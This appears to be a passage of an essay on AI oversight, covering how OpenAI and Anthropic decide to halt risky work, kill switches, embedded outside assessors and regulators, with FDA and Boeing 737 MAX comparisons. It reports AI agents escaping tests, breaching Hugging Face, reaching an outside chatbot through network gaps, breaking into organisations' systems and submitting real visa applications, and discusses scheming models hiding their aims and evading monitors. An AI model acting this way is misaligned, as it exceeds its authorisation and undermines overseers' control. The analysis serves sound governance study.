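The board's power to reverse a decision may also be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back on the board by the following March, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* recounts. That dispute wasn't about releasing a particular model, so it is only a rough guide, but a director who remembers it may hesitate to overrule Altman. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board has formal authority over releases, but how much real authority it has will be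 unclear until it opposes one.

Frequent staff changes can also weaken an internal check. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the head of OpenAI's preparedness team had left the role, less than a year after the company reassigned his predecessor. OpenAI said that one-year terms on the advisory group balance continuity with fresh perspectives. They may, but members have a reason to avoid repeated disagreements with the chief executive, who must approve another term.

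### Scoring the frameworks

SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, which it adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Each criterion is scored from 0% (the document doesn't mention it) to 100% (exemplary). A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

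The median company scored 18% overall and 20% for governance. Anthropic had the highest governance score, 49%, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. A company that copied the best existing provision for each governance criterion would have scored 75%. Companies could therefore improve their governance rules a great deal by copying one another.

The companies did best on go/no-go rules, which set out how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50%, and six of those scored 75%. They did much worse on naming risk owners, the people responsible for managing particular risks. Nine scored 25% or less, and only Microsoft reached 75%. Eight scored zero for having a senior executive whose job is to oversee risk. No company scored more than 50% for a clear commitment to halt development if its safeguards prove inadequate.

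OpenAI was among the nine companies with low scores for risk ownership, although its framework makes the chief executive responsible for accepting the remaining risk. The low score is reasonable because a chief executive who owns every risk can't spend much time on any of them. But it doesn't mean that nobody has authority to accept the risk, since a company can be clear about who approves a release without being clear about who should watch for a particular danger in the months before.

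The scores measure promises rather than conduct. For example, xAI promised to share test results, which SaferAI expected to include a published report on Grok 4, but xAI released the model without one. A company might also do more than it promises. SaferAI's method doesn't measure whether a rule is good, so a company could score well with a clear procedure that approves almost everything. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write G42's framework, which came third overall, but because SaferAI also chose the criteria, G42's score is weaker evidence than the others.

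California's SB 53 gives these documents some legal force, with fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. The fines may discourage companies from breaking their promises, but they also give companies a reason to make vague ones, because it is harder to prove that a company failed to "respond appropriately" to an alert than that it failed to stop a run within ten minutes.

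### Who stopped what in 2026

The blog post *The Price of Safety Claims* (2026) describes Altman's announcement on 18 August that OpenAI had paused part of its training. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on a model it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Altman said that standards for safety and monitoring had to catch up with what the models could do. OpenAI was responding to the breach of Hugging Face in July and to signs that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, was approaching the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. The new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin. OpenAI made this decision as an organisation, and had weeks to do so.

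In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that the model was the first to reach the Critical level. Its 2025 framework required it to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI therefore both wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it. It had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, so rewriting the framework wasn't in itself a way of evading the rule. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has improved a rule or adjusted it to suit a model it wants to release. SaferAI makes the same complaint about other companies that revise their frameworks without explaining why.

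The next stop came on 20 September, after an agent had reached an outside chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. A person soon began to look at the alert, but the run continued for about 2.5 hours until someone shut it down by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as explaining that the run hadn't stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

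The staff had noticed the problem quickly, so better detection would have helped little. They may have lacked a clear rule about who could end the run, or they may have taken the failure of the automatic stop as a sign that the run was allowed to continue. In the second case, the automatic stop had weakened human authority, because people waited for the software to end the run when they could have ended it themselves. A company could prevent this by telling the responder to stop any flagged run that is still going.

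After staff ended one run, OpenAI responded to the same signal by halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Deciding on the wider halt required knowledge that the responder probably didn't have, such as whether other runs had the same gap in their network. The halt also disrupted far more work, so it was reasonable for the organisation to make that decision.

OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that in internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI says the delay was its own decision, made because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company withheld approval rather than stopping something already under way. Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or a delegate makes that decision, though the engineers who ran the tests supplied the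 evidence.

Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that, after recently finding that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, it had halted outside tests of their hacking abilities. It had also paused for several weeks its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which an agent attempts tasks during reinforcement learning. The organisation made this decision too, and it was narrower than halting all training.

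Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to halt development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The state of the competition prompted the change, rather than anything a model had done. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the earlier policy, so engineers on a training run had no formal part in this one.

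The argument for the change is that a developer that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. But suppose two developers each promise to pause only if they are at least six months ahead. If they are three months apart when a danger appears, neither will pause, even though that is when both are under the most pressure to hurry. The promise would work best for a developer with a long lead, which could pause without falling behind anyway. Anthropic's pause in August shows that a company can stop some work without such a promise, but it is weaker evidence that the company would halt work on a whole model while a rival was close behind.

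These events show that companies sometimes stop work at a commercial loss. They are much weaker evidence about engineers, because a company announces a two-week pause but has little reason to announce that an engineer stopped a run for an hour. The public record would look much the same whether engineers used their authority to stop runs every day or hardly ever.

### A central switch that many people can use

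OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system for stopping research jobs that the company introduced in November. Each job has an ID number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing any output. Once someone orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks every job. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI didn't want to rely on each team's own code because research code changes often and varies between teams.

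The authority to use a central kill switch can be shared across a company. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, either a researcher or a monitoring system at OpenAI can order a stop. A reliable central switch may even make it easier to give many people this power, because they no longer have to understand another team's code to use it.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. Suppose that in September the responder spent 140 minutes unsure whether the run should stop and ten minutes stopping it. Control Room would have saved less than ten of those minutes. Letting the monitor order the stop, which Control Room now allows, could save nearly all 150. The remaining difficulty is making sure people don't wait for the monitor when it has missed something.

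Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports a test of the new monitoring on recorded activity from July. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, which would have given even a slow organisation plenty of time to act. But its designers already knew what had happened in July, so the test was easier than detecting a new kind of escape.

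CIOL points out that OpenAI hasn't published how often staff use Control Room or how many of the stops are false alarms. Both figures are needed to judge whether the threshold for stopping a job is sensible. It also matters who may restart the work. In July, OpenAI described a monitor for long sessions that can pause the model and alert the user, who may let it continue if the alarm seems false. This avoids needless delay, but the person who decides is also the one who wants the task finished. That arrangement is sensible for a session that edits a document but poor for one that has just tried to get round a security restriction.

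### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which OpenAI had allowed to examine its internal records of the breach.

OpenAI said that the three researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also claimed that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*), but didn't say publicly what else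 they had done.

The researchers believe that OpenAI used the information policy as a pretext. Korbak wrote that the only reason the company gave him, verbally and without details, was the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He thought the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property, and the researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

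The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. The researchers were prominent critics of fast AI development, which gives OpenAI a possible motive, but critics can also break rules. Korbak had earlier said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, which suggests the company had tolerated some open criticism. It would help to have written reasons and evidence of how OpenAI treated staff who shared similar information but hadn't criticised the company. An independent reviewer could examine both without making the sensitive material public.

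The dismissals could discourage other staff from raising concerns, even if OpenAI was right. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. In the earlier example, ten engineers who could each halt a run together caught about 97% of dangerous runs and missed 3%. If five of them become too worried about their jobs to speak, the team misses about 17%. The company's rules would not have changed, so a scorer who read its framework would give it the same mark.

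OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping some information secret, since details of how an agent escaped could help someone else cause another escape. OpenAI also said it agreed with the researchers' requests to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. Clearer rules would have helped both sides. If the company had listed what its contact with METR could share, and named someone who could approve doubtful cases within a day, it would be much easier to tell whether an alleged breach was real or a pretext.

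SB 53 protects employees who report danger if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous channel for reports.

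The law doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, so an employee who tells METR about a danger may have less protection than one who tells the attorney general. The law is also poorly suited to an on-call engineer who halts a run on a weak suspicion, because it protects people who report a danger with good reason and the engineer will often turn out to be wrong. A sailor who stops a flight on an aircraft carrier is safe from punishment even after a mistake, but an AI company would have to promise its engineers this protection itself.

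California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state still has to prove its allegations, so they don't yet count as evidence about how the company makes safety decisions or why it dismissed the researchers.

### Naming the person who decides

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish who can stop a dangerous project and who is responsible for letting it continue. They argue that a proper answer would include a named person responsible for the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can check, and a stop procedure that staff have used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped anything should say so.

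The company would also keep a record of each important decision, written before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still undo it. The public would see a summary, while an independent supervisor would hold the challengers' names so that junior staff could object safely. After a serious failure, reviewers would ask whether the decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time, because judging only by results would encourage managers to avoid any decision that might look bad later.

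OpenAI's account of the September incident would meet part of this standard, because it gives a date and several numbers and admits that the automatic stop failed. But it doesn't identify anyone who owned the decision to let the run continue for 2.5 hours. Naming the chief executive as the owner of releases wouldn't have helped, because he wasn't looking at the alert. The proposal would be most useful if companies also applied it to small decisions, by giving each training run a named person who is allowed to stop it and a deputy for when that person is asleep.

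Naming a responsible person can also do harm. Someone who expects personal blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend, such as halting every doubtful run or following a bad rule exactly. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that reviewing the quality of the decision reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. A company could also scapegoat the named person for a failure that began with understaffing or an impossible deadline. The record of who supplied evidence and who objected gives that person some protection, if the company can't edit it afterwards.

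They also propose that each company publish how long each new generation of its models took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope the team had set in advance. Suppose a company finishes a model every 60 days, and one team needs 80 days to review each of them. The team finishes the first review 80 days after the model is ready, the second 100 days after, and the fourth 140 days after. By then two newer models are waiting. Unless the company hires more reviewers or slows down, it will be building on models that nobody outside the project has finished checking.

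The times alone don't show whether a model is safe. A team could spend 80 days on the wrong questions, and a company could improve its figures by asking for a shorter review. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want companies to state in advance what a review must settle before the next step, and to let the supervisor record the times once there is a supervisor. They also suggest recording how long it takes to understand a warning, which was about two months for the traffic that OpenAI's engineers saw in May.

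Nobody has tried the whole scheme. The evidence for it is a list of 50 older arrangements, from football referees to vehicle recalls, in which someone outside the work could check it or stop it. These examples were chosen to fit the idea, so they show that such arrangements are common but not how often they work. The list includes several that failed badly. The easiest part, publishing the names and times, is still worth trying, because a single company could do it without slowing down and would lose little if it proved useless.

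### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

A named person with full authority may still not understand what they are approving. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. A safety case used to be good evidence that its writers understood the system, since they could hardly have written it otherwise. Now AI can write much of the document, and staff have less time to read it. A company might therefore have a convincing safety case that none of its staff could defend.

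Their method has two parts. The first is a written justification of the safety case. It has to show that the argument is consistent, rests on evidence, uses simplifications that are close enough to the truth for this decision, and fits what people outside the project know. For example, a safety case might incorrectly assume that every alert is independent of the others. That simplification may be harmless in a small trial but dangerous when thousands of agents share the same software.

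The second part is a personal statement by the decision-maker, with evidence that they understand four things: the decision, why it is framed that way, the system in its setting, and the argument that it is safe. They should be able to explain each one, reason with it, predict the effects of a change, challenge it, and revise it when new evidence appears. They also list what they don't understand and whether that matters. Someone who can recite the safety argument but can't predict what would happen if the monitor failed would do badly against these criteria.

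Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company that wants a frontier model to write code for robots that work alongside people. They considered the danger of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. They started from a published Google DeepMind safety case and played the roles of the people involved. Trying to justify their understanding led them to change the system and the safety case as well as the paperwork, which is promising. They also applied the method to the much more uncertain argument that building superhuman AI would kill everyone.

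The researchers devised the tests for decision-makers, but nobody took them. The trial showed that people who know the method well can fill in its documents. It didn't show whether a busy executive would complete the tests honestly, whether the tests would distinguish people who understand a system from people who have prepared good answers, or whether those who pass make better decisions. The researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know whether the tests are practical or effective.

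The method would also take time. Testing four subjects in five ways makes 20 tests, which at five minutes each would take an hour and 40 minutes, not counting preparation. That is reasonable before the release of a major model but far too long for every research job, although OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for each job in which a model acts as an agent. If one manager had to approve 200 such jobs a month, the tests alone would take about 333 hours, roughly twice a normal working month. The company would have to share the approvals among more people, approve whole classes of similar jobs, or accept that some approvals provide very little assurance.

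A company could test the idea more simply by removing an important piece of evidence from an old safety case, giving it to several executives and engineers, and counting how many notice the gap before they would have signed. If the engineers notice far more often, the company should either train the executives or let an engineer withhold approval. If nobody notices, moving the decision up or down the organisation won't help until someone learns to review safety cases properly.

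## What outside assessors and regulators can know and decide

Outside assessors and regulators review safety cases for systems that other people built. They seem likely to miss more gaps in the argument than a company's own executives, who can miss them too, but they can learn to discuss the field as its practitioners do. Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the laser builders, and his colleague Robert Evans called this ability interactional expertise in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), and distinguished it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the field's work. An outsider can acquire it through long conversation with practitioners, without ever doing the work.

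Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves, but had done none of their physics. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the field, and nine other researchers tried to tell which was the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins. In related experiments, colour-blind people, who had heard others discuss colours all their lives, were good at passing as people who aren't colour-blind, but people without perfect pitch, who had seldom heard anyone discuss it, were bad at passing as people who had it.

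Nine judges is a small number, and the questions involved no calculations. Sounding like a physicist is also easier than noticing when a physicist has made a mistake. The experiments didn't test Collins and Evans's plausible view that peer reviewers and managers of large projects rely on interactional expertise when they judge work outside their own specialism.

If Collins and Evans are right that some of what experts know is tacit and can be picked up only by spending time with them, an assessor at an AI company needs more than documents and a copy of the model. Engineers may also mention over lunch, or in the company's internal chat, that nobody trusts a certain monitor, and never put it in a report. But an assessor who spends years with the same engineers may come to share their blind spots.

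Organisations such as METR build and run their own tests, so they don't start as complete outsiders. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, also found some.

Reconstructing an incident was harder than looking for a weakness, because it requires understanding most of the evidence, while a search for weaknesses can stop after finding one. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones, and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong or missed key details.

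### The terms at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length. Most of the assessors' work concerns alignment, or whether a model does what its developers intend.

| Assessor | What it examines | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and records of flagged behaviour; two public reports |
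| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; can sample transcripts and monitoring records; a second study, of monitors, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027; may not publish results on models used only inside the company |
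| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo's six people will have about 500 working days between them, compared with 18 days on site for the three people who investigated the breach. They will also see records from training. Apollo Research had argued that tests of a finished model can't rule out scheming, because a model that has learned to hide its aims may pass them all. Earlier saved versions of the model might show when it began hiding its aims, and training records might show how the developer reacted to warning signs.

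OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

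The confirmation rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer can repeat a rumour or misremember a date. But if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, and the logs that would prove it are confidential, Apollo must ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. OpenAI may then be able to guess who made it. After the dismissals in October, that risk could be enough to keep an engineer quiet.

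OpenAI also decides in advance which staff may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Suppose 5 of 100 engineers know about a fault. Assessors who interview 20 engineers at random have a 68% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company picks the 20, it could leave out all five without intending to hide anything, because it might simply pick people who work on the agreed subject while the fault lies elsewhere.

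Critics compare these terms with Sam Altman's promise in September of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the radio station that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the internal chat. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's study covers less than METR had proposed. The blogger adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That may be the most serious omission, because what insiders know about whether a company keeps its promises is particularly hard to learn from a copy of a model.

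OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. This reply is a reasonable defence of a first trial, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why the trial fell short of Altman's promise, because OpenAI doesn't need an industry standard to give assessors accounts on its chat system.

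### Anthropic and the evaluators' own conditions

Anthropic went further with METR in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague. METR's other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects, can't see what the six learn.

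A month earlier, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had set out the least they thought companies should offer. The table compares four of their five conditions with the two companies' terms.

| Condition | OpenAI's first phase | Anthropic and METR |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors are independent and have no other significant business with the company | OpenAI chose the assessors and in many cases approves individual team members; Goodfire's work is mainly a service to OpenAI | Anthropic chose METR; it wants assessors who own no shares in it and don't depend on it financially |
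| Several organisations with different expertise | Four | METR, with two others at an early stage and narrower access |
| Assessors publish freely, apart from limited redactions | Varies by assessor | Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Selected material and people | Close, with the exceptions above |

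The forum's remaining condition is protection from retaliation, including secure funding for assessors who reach unwelcome conclusions. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive losing a developer's goodwill, though it would still lose its access. Apollo Research bars staff from any evaluation in which they have a financial interest and refuses work that would misrepresent its results. Such rules address financial conflicts better than they address an assessor's wish to be invited back.

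Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside assessors, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical risks, is in that tier for now.

Assessors have already published unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI doing AI research, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that a survey of how staff used the models had too few respondents to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic was free to answer the review, do more work or ignore it.

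It would have the same choice today, because none of the agreements at OpenAI or Anthropic gives an assessor the power to withhold approval or stop anything. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike Anthropic, a bank can't choose who examines it.

### Public powers over AI developers

The table compares the powers of public bodies that oversee AI with those of American regulators in three older industries.

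| Public body | Inspecting | Approving in advance | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (general AI models) | Can demand documents and test a model | No | Can make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is on the market |
| New York State, from 2027 | Receives incident reports | No | Can seek fines after a breach |
| Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force | Tells developers to report incidents | No | No |
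| Food and Drug Administration (medicines) | Reviews trial data and inspects factories | Yes | Can halt trials and withdraw approval |
| Federal Aviation Administration (aircraft) | Uses its own staff and companies' engineers | Yes | Can ground aircraft |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (power plants) | Has inspectors at each plant | Yes | Can order a shutdown |

The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of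 some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. In those cases, the Commission's right to demand information is much less useful.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

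Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. But the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks that may come from a model's development. On a narrow reading, the Commission can recall a model that customers are using but can't act against a more dangerous one still in training. On a broad reading, a company that already sells such models in Europe must also manage the risks of building them.

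American states have mostly required companies to disclose information. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours of identifying them. The bill the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version agreed with the governor dropped the ban.

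In a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), Zhang Ying notes that Illinois's SB 315 refers to developing AI models as well as deploying them. But Zhang finds that its main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, and that oversight of training is indirect, through assessments of internal use and annual outside audits.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Developers could have chosen a lenient certifier, unless the state revoked the designation of certifiers whose approved models caused harm. AB 1405, another Californian bill, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct, but it would not have given auditors power over developers.

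The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three.

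The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). In early December, the companies promised to have the internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, and the White House said the companies wanted the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*). Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work but needs the government and others to take part.

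The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October, could provide some of that involvement. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who has been a corporate lawyer and a financial regulator but not an AI researcher. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident disclosed by Anthropic, in which a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real one on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself told the government and made the incident public in October. In one of its first acts, the task force then announced that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and warned that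 "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Members of the task force discussed national standards for reporting incidents at a meeting on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials also asked federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, so that fear of punishment wouldn't keep companies from reporting them.

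Reducing penalties for companies that report incidents could encourage reports that the threat of fines would deter, but it also weakens one of the main reasons to prevent incidents. American aviation offers narrower protection. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting system can avoid a penalty, unless they caused an accident or committed a crime. A similar rule for AI companies could waive penalties for late paperwork and near misses but leave the companies liable for damage to third parties.

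### Approval on the model of medicines

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product until a public body has judged the evidence for it. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new medicine pays for the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results and decides whether to approve the medicine for particular uses. The reviewers know less about the medicine than the company does, but the company has to convince them.

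The best-known American example is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, didn't know that it harmed unborn children, but she found the safety data inadequate. She kept asking for more after reading a letter in a medical journal about nerve damage in patients. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961, when the FDA had still not approved it. Kelsey needed enough expertise to recognise an inadequate answer and the authority to withhold approval until she got a better one, but she didn't need to understand thalidomide better than its makers did.

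But the approval rule covered only sales. The company had already given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients, and some American children were born with defects as a result. Congress tightened the rules on trials in 1962. A company now has to send the FDA its plans before it tests a new drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. AI laws that apply only once a model is on the market leave a similar gap. Closing it would require a regulator to approve an earlier step, such as giving a new agent internet access or using it inside the company.

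Approval works less well when tests are a poor guide to later harm. Suppose a regulator watches an agent complete 3,000 test tasks without doing anything dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous behaviour were 1 in 1,000 tasks, the chance of seeing none would still be about 5%, so the test can barely rule that rate out. At that rate, an agent handling a million tasks a day would behave dangerously about 1,000 times a day. Clinical trials also miss rare side effects, but an AI model, unlike a drug, may detect that it is being tested and behave better. Its behaviour can also change when a customer gives it new tools.

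Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify several assumptions behind such tests, including that the testers have thought of every serious threat and uncovered everything the model can do. They argue that developers can't yet properly justify many of these assumptions, that regulators should make them try, and that developers should halt development if they can't. Applied strictly today, this rule might halt most frontier development, which some of its supporters would welcome. A milder version would limit what a model may do according to which assumptions its developer can justify.

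The timescales also differ. The FDA aims to review a standard new medicine in about ten months. In that time, a company that finished a model every 60 days would have produced five more. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, also argue that the product is hard to define, because many companies may modify and use the same model, and that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the harms. They conclude that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, though better testing could improve the fit.

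### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

A regulator that lacks staff or expertise can let a company's own engineers judge some of the evidence on its behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long done this with aircraft makers, as American law allows. An airliner has too many parts for government staff to check them all, and the engineers who designed a part usually know it best. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Flying became much safer over decades under this system.

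The engineers who acted for the FAA at Boeing remained Boeing employees. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to its managers. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised about 1,500 of these engineers. Early in the certification of the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated about a third of the certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 87%.

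The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing first designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed, and it could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on a single sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

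The transport department's inspector general found that FAA test pilots and flight test staff knew about the more powerful version of MCAS, but that key certification engineers didn't. The FAA had therefore used an outdated description to decide how closely to examine the software. A House of Representatives committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several of the engineers who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency.

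These engineers had knowledge that a distant regulator lacks, but they worked for a company with a strong interest in the evidence looking favourable. Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the engineers who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

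Taking the work back from Boeing wouldn't have solved everything. FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on a separate safety question, how to protect the MAX's rudder cables. After the first crash, the agency's analysts estimated that without a software fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA failed by accepting a risk it already knew about when it had the power to ground the planes.

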